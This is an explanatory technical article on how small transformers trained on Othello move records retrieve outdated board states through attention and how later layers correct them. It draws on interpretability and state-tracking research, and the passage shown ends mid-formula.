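# How transformers carry outdated state information across layers and how later layers correct it

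## What does it mean for a transformer to carry an outdated state?

A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, computes a vector at each position in a sequence and can draw on the vectors it computed at earlier positions. When the sequence describes a changing situation, some of what those earlier vectors encode stops being true, but the network still has to produce a correct answer. Researchers have studied this closely in small transformers that follow the board game Othello, where a disc can change colour several times in one game.

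The disc on D5, a tile near the middle of the board, starts out white. Black opens at C5, which turns it black. White replies at C6, which turns it white again, and Black plays D6, which turns it black once more. White then plays C4, which captures two other discs and leaves D5 unchanged. A model given only the moves "C5, C6, D6, C4" gets no direct information about D5, because that tile is filled when the game begins and so no move in any game names it. To conclude that D5 is black, the model has to infer who made each move, which lines of discs each move closed off, and which capture of D5 came last.

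If the model did this correctly at White's first move, the vector it computed there encodes a white D5. One move later, that is an outdated state, meaning information that was correct until a later event changed the facts. (A state here is the set of facts that hold at a given step, such as the colour of every disc after a given move.) He, Ge and colleagues (2024) conjectured in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the part of the model that copies information from move to move "may inevitably retrieve outdated board states from earlier moves". They suggested that newer states usually compensate, as do internal signals that mark a disc as just flipped, but that sometimes "wrong board states take the lead" and the model makes a wrong decision.

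The conjecture takes up a few lines in a discussion of future work, where he and his colleagues called it "speculative". They gave it as an example of what they hoped to study under the name "Transformer Pathology", the search for the internal features behind a model's undesired outputs. They left it untested because they considered their analysis tools too poorly trained for the job. One part of the conjecture could also be true without the other. A model might retrieve outdated states at every move and never err because of it, or it might err for some unrelated reason.

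### The rules that matter

Othello starts with two black and two white discs in the centre of an 8 × 8 board. The players take turns placing a disc of their own colour on an empty tile. The new disc must flank at least one of the opponent's discs, meaning that an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of them lies between the new disc and another of the same colour. The player then flips every flanked disc to their own colour. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, sort illegal moves by the rule they break: placing on an occupied tile, flanking nothing, or making a move that only the other player could legally make. Black goes first in most descriptions. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, have White start, which only swaps the names of the colours.

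A player with no legal move has to pass, and the game ends when neither player can move. The standard transcripts leave passes out, so when one player moves twice in a row, the model can only infer this from the board. The model in *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) has a vocabulary of 60 words, one for each tile that players can fill, and no word for a pass. *MetaOthello* (2026), a framework for variants of the game, does include an explicit pass among its moves.

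Discs never leave the board. Whether a tile is occupied therefore depends only on whether its name has come up in the list, in whatever order, and a record that a tile is occupied never expires. A record of its colour can expire at any move. An ordinary program would handle this by keeping a single board and overwriting it: *MetaOthello* formalises the game in just this way, with an update rule $U$ that takes a move and the old board and returns the new one, so that after $k$ moves

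$$B_k = U(m_k, B_{k-1}).$$

A transformer has no such board to overwrite.

### How a transformer stores what it computes

In the Othello models each position in the sequence is one move. (Places on the board are always "tiles" here, to keep the two apart.) The model converts the move at a position into a vector, and a stack of layers then adds to that vector. The running total is the residual stream. Each layer contributes to it twice, first through attention, which can bring in information from other positions, and then through an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that transforms each position separately without reading any other. In the notation of Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, slightly simplified, the stream at position $t$ goes from layer $l$ to layer $l+1$ like this:

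$$x_t^{\text{mid}} = x_t^{l} + \sum_{h} \text{Att}_h^{l}, \qquad x_t^{l+1} = x_t^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}^{l}(x_t^{\text{mid}}),$$

where $h$ runs over the layer's attention heads. More briefly, x(l+1) = x(l) + attention + MLP. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field that reverse-engineers neural networks, unroll the recursion: the stream after any layer equals the initial vector plus the outputs of every attention module and MLP so far. Their version omits layer normalisation, a rescaling step that they treat as roughly a constant factor for a given input.

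Each layer can only add to this sum, so it cannot delete what an earlier layer wrote. It can cancel an earlier vector by adding one that points the opposite way, or it can add enough contrary evidence that the next component to read the stream produces the right result. Here, "correction" means any later contribution that does either of these things to outdated or wrong information.

An attention head does two jobs, and one can analyse them apart. The query-key (QK) circuit determines which positions the head reads from. For a head at position $i$ it computes a score for each available position $j$,

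$$\text{score}_{ij} = x_i\, W_Q W_K^{\top} x_j^{\top},$$

and a softmax turns the scores into weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. The value-output (OV) circuit determines what the head copies from there, and in what form. From position $j$ it adds

$$A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

to the stream at $i$ (the vectors here are columns, where the score formula has them as rows). The matrix $W_O W_V$ is the same for every pair of positions and every game. A head can thus read more or less from a given move, but it applies one fixed transformation to whatever it finds there. The conjecture of He and colleagues is about this OV step.

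At each layer, a position reads only from itself and earlier positions, and it reads only the output of the layer below. Later moves therefore cannot change the stream at an earlier position. In the example, position 2 continues to encode D5 as white for the rest of the game. If a head at position 4 reads the board from position 2, it also reads D5 as white.

Any transformer that tracks a changing situation carries outdated states in a trivial sense, because its earlier positions hold descriptions of earlier moments. Those descriptions are correct for their moments and do no harm. The conjecture concerns copies of them at later positions. Once an attention head has added "D5 is white" to the residual stream at position 4, that stream contains a false statement about the current board, and something else added to the stream has to outweigh it before the model picks a move.

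### Two models called Othello-GPT

Li and colleagues built the original Othello-GPT to test whether a network trained only to predict the next item in a sequence forms an internal representation of whatever produced the sequence. The model has 8 layers with 8 attention heads each, a 512-dimensional residual stream, and about 25 million parameters. They trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves, given only as move lists, with no board or rules. The aim was to predict a legal move rather than a good one, and the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. Memorization alone cannot explain this, since a version trained without games that open with C5, a quarter of the game tree, did nearly as well. A copy trained on human championship games made far more errors, and most later studies leave it aside.

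Most studies use this 8-layer design, with either the released weights or a retrained copy. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the common view that the model first updates a representation of the board, then uses it to predict legal moves. Other architectures can also learn the task. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on the same transcripts. With the full set of random games, all seven learned to produce legal moves almost without fail.

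He and colleagues trained their own Othello-GPT with 6 layers, a 128-dimensional stream and about 1.2 million parameters, roughly a twentieth of the original. They also removed dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and so encourages it to keep several copies of the same information. Both changes make the model easier to analyze, but slightly lower its rate of legal moves (99.5% against 99.9%). The conjecture came from examining this 6-layer model, while most of the evidence that bears on it comes from the 8-layer one, and a mechanism in one may not exist in the same form in the other.

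### Reading the board out of the activations

To find out what a residual stream encodes, researchers train a probe, a separate small classifier that takes the stream as input and predicts a fact such as the colour of D5. A linear probe is the simplest kind. It multiplies the stream by a matrix and picks the highest score:

$$p(x) = \text{softmax}(W x).$$

With three possible answers for each of 64 tiles, a full set of linear probes comes to 192 directions in the model's activation space.

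Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The error rates of linear probes never fell below 20%, while probes with an extra nonlinear layer got down to 1.7%, which suggested that the model stored the board nonlinearly. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, noticed neurons that fired on every other move, and found that the model linearly encodes whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. The model produces moves for both sides, and swapping all the colours turns Black's legal moves into White's, so this relative coding lets it use a single set of rules.

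A linear probe for "black" fails on such a coding. Let $s$ be $+1$ when the current player is Black and $-1$ when it is White, and let $m$ be $+1$ when the disc is the current player's and $-1$ when it is the opponent's. The disc is black exactly when $s \cdot m = +1$, and no weighted sum of $s$ and $m$ reproduces their product. A probe that Nanda trained on only the odd moves, or only the even ones, avoided this problem because $s$ is nearly always constant across those moves.

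Nanda and colleagues raised the accuracy of linear probes on the 8-layer model from about 75% to over 99% in the later layers by changing the labels to mine, yours and empty. Hazineh and colleagues found almost the same figures in a model they trained themselves. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a re-examination of probing results, repeated the comparison on the released weights and got 0.745 with the old labels and 0.986 with the new ones. It also measured how much of the board can be predicted from where discs were placed, ignoring flips. Probes with the new labels closed 92% of the gap between that baseline and perfect accuracy, so they are detecting captures.

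In the relative coding, a disc's label changes at every move, even when the disc isn't flipped. The table below shows the opening game again, with D5 and its neighbour E5, which is black from the start. In this table, "mine" means the disc belongs to the player who has just moved.

| Move | Discs captured | D5 colour | D5 label | E5 colour | E5 label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Black C5 | D5 | black | mine | black | mine |
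| 2. White C6 | D5 | white | mine | black | yours |
| 3. Black D6 | D5 | black | mine | black | mine |
| 4. White C4 | C5, D4 | black | yours | black | yours |

E5 never changes colour, so its label alternates with every move. D5 changes colour three times and keeps the same label until move 4, the only move that doesn't flip it. As long as nobody passes, a captured disc keeps its label and every other disc already on the board switches labels. The switch does not by itself make anything outdated. E5 is black at both move 3 and move 4, and a fixed rule (reversing the labels when reading from the opponent's move) converts one description into the other. Some of the heads that retrieve earlier boards do roughly this. No fixed rule can correct the white D5 at position 2, because the correction requires information about move 3.

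Papers differ on whose viewpoint counts as "mine". He and colleagues use the viewpoint of the player who has just moved, as in the table. Hazineh and colleagues use that of the colour about to play, and Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, also call the side whose turn it is "current". Nanda and colleagues write of the "current player" and assign Black to odd timesteps, which fits either reading depending on whether move numbering starts at zero or one. Changing the convention swaps "mine" and "yours" throughout the table but doesn't change the model.

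An accurate probe does not prove that the model uses the information the probe finds. Nanda points out that a powerful enough probe could extract the list of moves and compute the board itself. Changing the activations and observing the output provides better evidence. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction for one tile to the stream and compared the model's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The average number of errors per board fell from 2.72 without the edit to 0.10 with it. Lee and colleagues obtained near-zero errors even when they changed several tiles at once.

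These edits also gave an early hint of the conjectured behaviour. Li and colleagues expected that changing the activations at one layer would rarely work, because later layers take in earlier board representations that the edit has not touched, so they repeated the edit at every layer from their starting point upwards. However, Hazineh and colleagues often succeeded by editing a single layer, mainly in the middle layers and early in the game.

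### Features, attribution, ablation and patching

Probes find only what someone thought to look for. Dictionary features come from the other direction. A sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild an activation from as few ingredients as possible, writes the activation as

$$x \approx \sum_i w_i\, d_i,$$

where the $d_i$ are directions from a large learned dictionary and most of the weights $w_i$ are zero. Many of these directions turn out to have a readable meaning. In the 6-layer model He and colleagues found one that is active when the tile f-1 holds an opponent's disc, and another for b-3 being a legal move. There are also flipped features, directions that mark a disc as captured by the current move, and these are one of the two things that the conjecture credits with correcting outdated boards. The dictionaries had a serious flaw, as their makers say: about three quarters of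 the units in each one were dead.

Direct attribution credits a result to the components that added to it. Because the residual stream is a sum, the amount of it that lies along some direction $d$, say "D5 is mine", splits exactly into one share per component:

$$d \cdot x^{L} = d \cdot x^{0} + \sum_{k} \left( d \cdot \text{Attn}_k + d \cdot \text{MLP}_k \right).$$

A negative share means the component pushed the other way, which is how one would see a head writing an outdated colour and a later layer writing against it. He et al. extend the method to dictionary features, approximating the nonlinear MLPs, and trace a feature back through the heads to the earlier moves that contributed to it. They did this on selected inputs and "claim no universal understanding" of the model.

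Ablation replaces an activation with zero or with its average over many inputs and measures what changes. It tests whether a component matters, whereas attribution shows only what the component wrote. He et al. distinguish causal ablation, which recomputes every later layer, from direct ablation, which holds the layers in between fixed and measures only the immediate effect.

Patching replaces the activation with the one the model computed on a different input. One could run the model on two nearly identical games, only one of which includes a capture, then copy a single head's output from one run into the other. If the predicted moves change to match the game the output came from, that head's output was carrying the difference.

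Both methods can put the network in conditions that never occurred in training, and both can understate a component's importance when another part of the network makes up for its loss. Nanda saw a sign of this in the 8-layer model, where the last MLP normally counted against one move but did so less when he patched something upstream. He suspected that dropout was the cause. This complicates a conjecture about compensation, because an experimenter who removes the correction may find that the model still plays a legal move.

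## Why does attention bring back information that is out of date?

Most of the board after any move was already in place one move earlier, so copying it from an earlier position saves a transformer a lot of computation. In the opening described above, no move changes more than three tiles, and a board from one or two moves ago is right about nearly all the others. But a later position can read the older board without being able to update it, and often has to read that board before it is complete.

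### Positions and layers

Picture the computation as a grid with a column for each move and a row for each layer. The residual stream carries information up a column, and attention carries it from earlier columns to later ones. In the notation of Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, slightly simplified, an attention step is

$$z_t^{l} = \text{Attn}\left(x_t^{l}, \{x_1^{l}, \dots, x_{t-1}^{l}\}\right),$$

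where $x_t^{l}$ is the stream at position $t$ as it enters layer $l$. The layer index is the same throughout. At move 4, layer 3 reads what moves 1 to 3 held on entering layer 3, after two layers of processing, and has no access to anything the higher layers computed there. When a model generates a game move by move, those higher-level results already exist. Fan and colleagues explain that transformers leave them unused because training processes all positions in parallel.

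Suppose an 8-layer model completes its board in layer 6. Position 4 can then read position 3's completed board only from layer 7 onwards, when its own board should already be complete. Any reading that helps to build the board has to happen in layer 6 or below, where the boards at earlier positions are still unfinished. This rules out the design a programmer would probably try first, a module that works out which discs a move flips and applies the result to the previous board. To work out what D6 flips, the module needs the disc colours left by earlier moves. Those colours are the module's own outputs at earlier positions, and they are produced in too late a layer for it to read.

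An attention head also can't skip only the tiles that have changed, because its OV circuit applies the same transformation in every game, while the changed tiles differ from game to game. The 8-layer model can't assign a head to each tile either, since it has 64 tiles to track and only eight heads per layer. These limits are probably why He and colleagues thought that retrieving outdated boards might be inevitable.

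A model could avoid the problem by reading only the moves themselves, since "Black played D6 at move 3" stays true. But it would then have to recompute every capture in the game at each position.

### What can be wrong with a retrieved board

An attention head at move 4, White's C4, can retrieve misleading information for three reasons, but only the first makes the information outdated in the sense used here.

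| What is wrong | Example | What puts it right |
|---|---|---|
| It was true and has changed | Position 2 encodes D5 as white, but D6 has since turned it black | Information about the later move |
| It is only partly computed | In the lowest layers, position 3 does not yet encode the capture of D5 | More layers |
| It uses the other player's labels | Position 3 encodes E5 as "mine", because Black had just moved | Reversing the labels |

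The fixed rule described earlier is enough to reverse the labels. Partly computed information may be a guess that was never true of any board, so it would be wrong to call it outdated. A colour that has since changed is a different problem. Further processing at position 2 could not correct it, because the move that changed D5 had not happened yet.

The first two problems can also combine. Position 4 may read from position 3 after position 3 has copied D5 from position 2 but before it has corrected the copy. Position 4 then receives an outdated colour, though position 3 will have the right one a layer or two later. A wrong colour in the middle of the network is not enough to identify which of these happened.

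### A chain of captures

The same opening, extended by two legal moves, shows how captures build on one another.

| Move | Captures | What the capture depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Black C5 | D5 | D5 is white at the start |
| 2. White C6 | D5 | Move 1 turned D5 black |
| 3. Black D6 | D5 | Move 2 turned D5 white |
| 4. White C4 | C5, D4 | No earlier capture |
| 5. Black B3 | C4 | Move 3 turned D5 black |
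| 6. White B4 | C4 | Move 5 turned C4 black |

At move 5, the disc on B3 captures C4 only because D5, at the other end of the diagonal, is black. If D5 were still white, B3 would capture nothing. The capture at move 6 therefore depends on move 5, which in turn depends on moves 3, 2 and 1.

After move 6, C4 is white. If the model instead uses the colour from position 5, when C4 was black, this one outdated disc makes three illegal moves for Black look legal: A4, C7 and F4. Each seems to trap a line of white discs between the new black disc and C4.

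### One layer per move

The direct way to get the board right is to update it one move at a time. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) describes how a transformer could do this. Layer 1 computes the state after the first input, layer 2 uses it to compute the state after the second, and so on. On the grid, the boards appear along a diagonal.

| | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 |
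|---|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 4 | board 1 | board 2 | board 3 | board 4 |
| After layer 3 | board 1 | board 2 | board 3 | move only |
| After layer 2 | board 1 | board 2 | move only | move only |
| After layer 1 | board 1 | move only | move only | move only |

A full game of Othello has 60 moves, and Othello-GPT's context holds 59, as Cao and colleagues note. This method handles one move per layer, so the model's eight layers would cover only eight moves, with none left to work out which moves are legal. To cover all 59, each layer would have to handle more than seven moves at once. Liu and colleagues point out that the width this takes grows exponentially with the number of moves, unless the model exploits some structure in the task. There are about two trillion ordered sequences of seven different tiles from Othello's 60 playable ones, although far fewer are legal.

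Fan and colleagues tested small transformers on tasks with this kind of dependence. In one task, an agent in a small grid takes 100 random actions (step forward, turn left or turn right), and the model has to predict where the agent ends up. The effect of a step depends on which way the agent is facing and whether it has reached an edge, and the model can determine these only by working through the earlier actions. The transformer reached 68% accuracy. In another task, the transformer had to run programs of 100 statements, with assignments, increments and conditionals. With three variables, it got 33.7% right, and going from four layers to eight raised this only to 47.4%. With five variables, the eight-layer model did worse than the four-layer one.

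Liu and colleagues proved that two layers are enough for a transformer to track an agent moving left and right along a line with a wall at each end, however many steps the agent takes. An earlier conclusion by Fan and colleagues, that a transformer "can only update its state the same number of times as it has layers", is therefore too strong as a general rule. The grid task is harder than the line task, but its transformer was also trained on only 10,000 sequences, so the architecture may not explain the whole shortfall.

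Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, make the most general version of the depth argument. They write the update of a state $s$ by a new input $x$ as

$$s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t).$$

If $f$ can be any function, the model needs $s_{t-1}$ before it can compute $s_t$, so $s_t$ must be in a deeper layer than $s_{t-1}$. Each new input moves the state deeper until the model runs out of layers. Well before then, the state is too deep for the shallow layers at all later positions to access.

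Mozer and colleagues give the example of a man who takes the day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, first treated this as a river bank and advised on footwear, then said he would very likely find a cash machine there. They explain the reversal with earlier experiments on Gemma 2, a smaller Google model, in which "bank" was ambiguous in the shallow layers and was resolved to the river meaning only in deeper ones. If the meaning is resolved in layer 6, the first five layers at every later word have to work with the ambiguous version. Mozer and colleagues acknowledge that newer models are much less prone to this mistake. Nothing in the story changes, so the example shows partly computed information rather than an outdated state.

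The same limit applies to Othello, though. Suppose the MLP in layer 4 registers that D6 captured D5. Later positions can first read the new colour in layer 5. In layers 1 to 4, any later position that reads from position 3 gets either the old colour or none. Designs that feed deep results back to shallow layers, or models that write out their intermediate steps, can avoid this limit, but Othello-GPT does neither.

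### Combining updates instead of states

The depth argument assumes that the model must apply updates one at a time, in order. Some tasks don't require this, because the model can combine the updates with each other before it has computed the state they apply to.

Shuffling objects is a simple example. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) write a shuffle as a list of destinations, so 42315 sends the first object to the fourth place, sends the fourth to the first, and leaves the others where they are. It turns ABCDE into DBCAE. A second shuffle, 12534, turns that into DBAEC. Two more, 21345 (which swaps the first two places) and 12354 (which swaps the last two), give BDAEC and then BDACE, so applying the shuffles one at a time takes four rounds.

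It can also take two rounds. The first round combines the first pair of shuffles into 32514 and, at the same time, the second pair into 21354. The second round combines these into 31425, which turns ABCDE directly into BDACE. Combining the second pair doesn't require knowing what order the objects are in after the first pair.

In a transformer, each layer can double the number of shuffles that a position has combined:

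$$h_{t,l} = a_{t-2^l+1} \cdots a_t,$$

where $a_t$ is the shuffle at position $t$ and $h_{t,l}$ is what the position holds after layer $l$. The number of layers then grows with the logarithm of the sequence length, so 100 shuffles take seven layers. A combined shuffle is also a safe thing to retrieve. It describes how to get from one order to another, and no later shuffle can make it false. A model that works this way has no outdated states to correct.

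Li, Guo and Andreas tested whether trained models do this. They trained Pythia and GPT-2 language models, mainly a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, on sequences of 100 shuffles of three or five objects, asking for the order after every shuffle. They then changed the first shuffle in a sequence, restored the original activations for a stretch of early positions at one layer, and checked whether the original answer came back. In deeper layers, they had to restore exponentially longer stretches. Linear probes could also recover the final order for exponentially longer sequences at higher layers. Both results fit the doubling scheme. They found no evidence in any model of step-by-step updating, which would have produced linear growth.

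Li, Guo and Andreas also found a second method. Some models first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which takes only a few layers, and then combined shuffles to determine the rest. When the researchers patched the middle layers of these models, the answers had the wrong parity. The order of the training data could determine which method a model learned. Both kinds of model were almost perfect up to about the length of their training sequences and then failed abruptly, although those that only combined shuffles generally stayed accurate on longer sequences. The researchers caution that their tests are necessary but not sufficient evidence for either algorithm, and they leave open whether models use the same methods on other tasks.

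### Is there a shortcut for Othello?

Combining shuffles works because two shuffles of five objects make another shuffle of five objects, which takes no more space to write down than either one. In Othello, though, the discs that a move at B3 captures depend on the discs along its lines, and the discs that a move at B4 captures next depend on the result. A rule for "B3, then B4" that works on any board has to cover both sets of lines and how they interact, and the rule gets longer with each added move.

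Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can track any system with a finite number of states using a depth that grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. But their general construction needs a width that grows with the number of states, and an MLP width that grows with the square of that number. If each of Othello's 60 playable tiles can be black, white or empty and the four central ones black or white, there are about $7 \times 10^{29}$ boards. Most of them could never occur in a game, but those that could still far outnumber the residual stream's 512 dimensions. Liu and colleagues also prove that for a large class of systems the depth need not grow with the sequence length, but their bound on the depth then grows with the square of the number of states, which makes it useless for Othello.

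Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, show that a more realistic transformer, with a single set of weights for every input length, can recognise regular languages with depth that grows logarithmically with input length. This task includes tracking any fixed, finite set of states. By their calculation, 32 layers are enough for strings of up to 107 symbols and 80 layers for strings of up to 440,000. That is about four layers for each doubling of the length, so nearly 30 would be enough for 59 moves. A trained network might manage with fewer. In their experiments, the depth that models needed did grow logarithmically, as the theory predicts.

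*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts tasks by the kind of update they involve, comparing them to updates of variables in a program. The easiest kind sets a variable once, permanently. Next come overwriting it with a new value, changing it by reference to itself (`x = x + 5`) and setting it from another variable (`x = y`). Whether a tile is occupied is clearly the first kind. A capture looks like an overwrite, since it gives the disc a definite colour whatever happened to it before. If each position already had a list of its own captures, the model could find the colour of D5 by looking up the latest move that placed or captured it, and the paper proves that a single layer of idealised attention can do that. Real attention would need to give that move the highest score. Yu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *InfoFlow*, prove for a related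 kind of transformer that retrieving anything but the top-scoring position takes a very large number of parameters.

The hard part is getting the list of captures, which depends on the board. Othello as a whole technically falls into the easiest class, because every move adds a disc and so no board can recur. This guarantees that some transformer can follow the game exactly, but not that eight layers are enough or that a transformer will learn to do it in practice. Transformers trained on the paper's benchmark failed on longer sequences even for variables set only once, and they could not learn the hardest tasks even at the lengths they trained on. Li, Guo and Andreas had more success with shuffles of five objects, which are in that hardest class, on sequences of 100.

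So Othello has no obvious exact shortcut, though none of these results rules one out. The 8-layer models predict legal moves almost without fail, so they must have found a method that nearly always works. This is less surprising because, as Mozer and colleagues point out, a model can split a state into parts and update each one separately. A capture in one corner doesn't have to wait for a capture in another, so the depth required depends on the longest chain of dependent captures rather than the number of moves. In the six-move example, that chain has five captures.

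The other feature is that every move in a transcript is legal, which reveals information about the board. When Black plays B3 at move 5, the only disc next to it is C4. A legal move must capture something, so this one must have captured C4, which means D5 must be black. A model can work this out from the list of occupied tiles, without following D5 through its three captures. The inference is definite only when a single line could have produced a capture. Later in the game, a new disc often touches several others, and the legality of the move then shows only that at least one of those lines produced a capture.

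## How do Othello-GPT's attention heads retrieve earlier board states?

Most of Othello-GPT's attention heads read from only one player's moves. After White's C4, the fourth move of the example opening, one head may read positions 2 and 4, where White moved, while another reads positions 1 and 3, where Black moved. Nanda and colleagues found such heads in the 8-layer model by plotting their attention weights, which alternate between high and low from one position to the next. A head that reads only one player's moves can use the same rule to convert the mine/yours labels on all the boards it reads.

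### One player's moves at a time

Here, "own" moves are those of the player who has just moved. At position $i$, a head that reads own moves attends to positions $i$, $i-2$, $i-4$ and so on, while a head that reads the opponent's moves attends to $i-1$, $i-3$ and so on.

Hazineh and colleagues sorted the heads of their 8-layer model by what each head attends to. The researchers use "mine" for the colour about to play. This report uses the opposite convention, so the table swaps their two labels.

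| Layer | Own moves | Opponent's moves | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 87% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 25% | 62% | 13% |
| 6 | 37.5% | 50% | 13% |
| 7 | 12% | 10% | 78% |
| 8 | 26% | 0% | 73% |

Each layer has eight heads, so 12.5% corresponds to one head. Nanda and colleagues list two first-layer heads that attend to "my" moves and three that attend to "yours". These counts match the first row if "my" refers to the player who has just moved.

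Other types of head predominate in the last two layers. Some attend only to the first move of the game, and some in layer 8 attend only to one of the two latest positions. Heads that fix on the first move may be idle, since softmax attention weights must sum to one even when a head has nothing useful to retrieve. Heads that follow one player spread their attention over the whole game in the early layers but attend only to the closest moves in later layers. That would make sense if the boards at nearby positions already include the effects of older moves by then.

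The split does not require many layers. *Probing Emergent World Representations in Transformer Networks*, an earlier report on the same project by Chiu, Hazineh and Zhang, found the alternating pattern in all eight heads of a one-layer model.

### Keeping or reversing a label

The disc on E5, which stays black throughout the first four moves, illustrates the reason for the split. Its label at positions 1 to 4 is mine, yours, mine, yours. If a single head at position 4 read all four positions equally and applied the same transformation to each, the two "mine" labels would cancel the two "yours" labels, and the head would retrieve nothing about the disc.

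Two specialised heads avoid this. Let $d$ be the direction in the residual stream that points from "E5 is yours" to "E5 is mine". A head that reads own moves should keep the label, and one that reads the opponent's moves should reverse it:

$$W_O W_V\, d \approx \lambda d \quad \text{(own moves)}, \qquad W_O W_V\, d \approx -\lambda d \quad \text{(opponent's moves)},$$

with $\lambda$ positive. The first head finds "yours" at positions 2 and 4 and writes "yours". The second finds "mine" at positions 1 and 3, reverses it and also writes "yours". Both are right, because White has just moved and E5 is black.

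For D5, the same two heads write conflicting labels. The head that reads the player's own moves copies the outdated "mine" from position 2, while the head that reads the opponent's moves finds "mine" at position 3 and correctly reverses it to "yours". Having separate heads for each player's moves solves only the labelling problem, so a head can still copy an outdated state.

Chiu and colleagues found no structure in the OV circuits of their one-layer model when they computed the eigenvalues of each head's OV matrix. A positive eigenvalue means that the matrix preserves some direction, and a negative one means that it reverses some direction. They expected few positive eigenvalues, since a legal move never repeats an earlier move and the model has no reason to copy moves into its predictions. Instead they found about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, distributed like those of a random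 matrix, and said they did not know how to interpret this.

The result is weak evidence against the keep-or-reverse account. In a one-layer model, the heads read the raw moves before any layer has computed a board, so they have no colour labels to keep or reverse. The eigenvalues also reflect every direction in the matrix, so they could look random overall even if a head treated the 64 colour directions in an orderly way.

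### How a head finds the opponent's moves

The QK circuit has to produce a high score when the two positions belong to different players. He and colleagues worked out how one head in their 6-layer model does this. They replaced the residual stream at each of the two positions with its dictionary features, so that the attention score becomes a sum over pairs:

$$\text{score}_{ij} \approx \sum_k \sum_l c_k\, c_l \left( d_k\, W_Q W_K^{\top} d_l^{\top} \right).$$

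Here $c_k$ is the strength of feature $k$ at the position that attends, $c_l$ is the strength of feature $l$ at the position it attends to, and the bracket is a fixed number for each pair of features. When the bracket is large and positive, the head attends strongly if both features are present.

They applied this to a head in the second layer that reads the opponent's moves, examining its attention from position 14 to position 13. The most important features all indicate a white move at position 13 and a black move at position 14. At both positions, one of the main contributors is the position embedding, a vector that the model adds at the start to mark each move's place in the sequence. Because the players alternate, an odd or even position number is enough to identify who moved, unless someone has passed.

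The model seems to keep position information in a convenient form. *othello gpt 1* (2025), a blog post about an 8-layer model trained on a 6 × 6 board, reports that the original position embedding had become unreadable by the third layer. But a new probe, trained only to pick out odd, even, first and last positions, was 100% accurate from the first layer's attention output up to the seventh layer.

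The method from He and colleagues explains individual scores but not how the softmax weights them relative to one another. This limits its use for studying outdated boards. It can explain why a head attends more to the opponent's moves, but not how much more weight the head puts on the latest of them than on one from ten moves ago.

### The first layer retrieves moves

Heads in the first layer can't retrieve an outdated board state because the model hasn't computed one at any token position yet. They can read only the moves and their places in the sequence.

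Nanda and colleagues describe these heads as broadcasting moves to later positions. They passed each move's embedding through the first layer's OV circuits and compared the result with the probe's direction for "this tile is empty". The average cosine similarity was −0.862, where −1 means exactly opposite directions, so the heads mark the move's tile as "not empty" at later positions. A probe's accuracy at telling empty from filled tiles rose from 76.8% before the first attention step to 98.9% directly after it.

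They also measured which heads carry this signal. In 4,569 partial games that include the move A4, they replaced A4 with another move that kept the game legal and recorded how each head's output changed. When A4 was the player's own move, the heads for own moves carried the signal, and when it was the opponent's, the heads for the opponent's moves did. The heads that carry a move therefore also indicate who placed the disc.

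Some first-layer heads seem to signal that a move was played, regardless of which player made it. The case study *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* tracks whether B4 is already filled when a player takes A4, across 50 games. Three heads send a strong signal from the position of B4 to the position of A4, except in the five games where B4 comes after A4. The attention weights of these heads stay roughly constant, and the difference comes from the OV side, which produces a spike when the input is the move B4. The study numbers the heads 1, 4 and 5, counting from zero. Counting from one, they are heads 2, 5 and 6, the three missing from Nanda and colleagues' list of first-layer heads that follow one player.

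*How High Is 0.6?* reports that a linear probe given only who placed each disc, with no information about captures, is about 80% accurate. Hazineh and colleagues' probes reach 91% after the first layer. To do better, later layers have to use disc colours that earlier layers computed, which can become outdated.

One odd exception to the division of labour is a third-layer head that *othello gpt 1* identifies in the 6 × 6 model. The head deals mainly with one tile, D5, which starts empty on that smaller board. From any later position in the game, the head reads the position where a player took D5 and writes "D5 is not empty". If nobody has taken D5 yet, it reads the first position and writes "D5 is empty". More than half of the variance in the head's output lies along the direction that encodes whether D5 is empty. The model already has this information after its first layer, and *othello gpt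 1* found no explanation for why a later head recomputes it.

### Tracing one feature to three moves

He and colleagues' decomposition of the OV circuit shows what a later head brings in. It expands the stream at every position $j$ that a head $h$ reads into the dictionary features $k$ that each lower module $m$ (the embedding, an attention layer or an MLP) wrote there. The output of the whole attention layer at position $i$ is then approximately

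$$\text{Out}_i \approx \sum_h \sum_j A_{ij}^{h}\, W_O^{h} W_V^{h} \sum_m \sum_k w_{k,j}^{m}\, d_k^{m} .$$

To explain why some feature $Y$ is active in the output, one multiplies by the row $e_Y$ of the autoencoder that detects $Y$. The contribution of a single earlier feature through a single head is then

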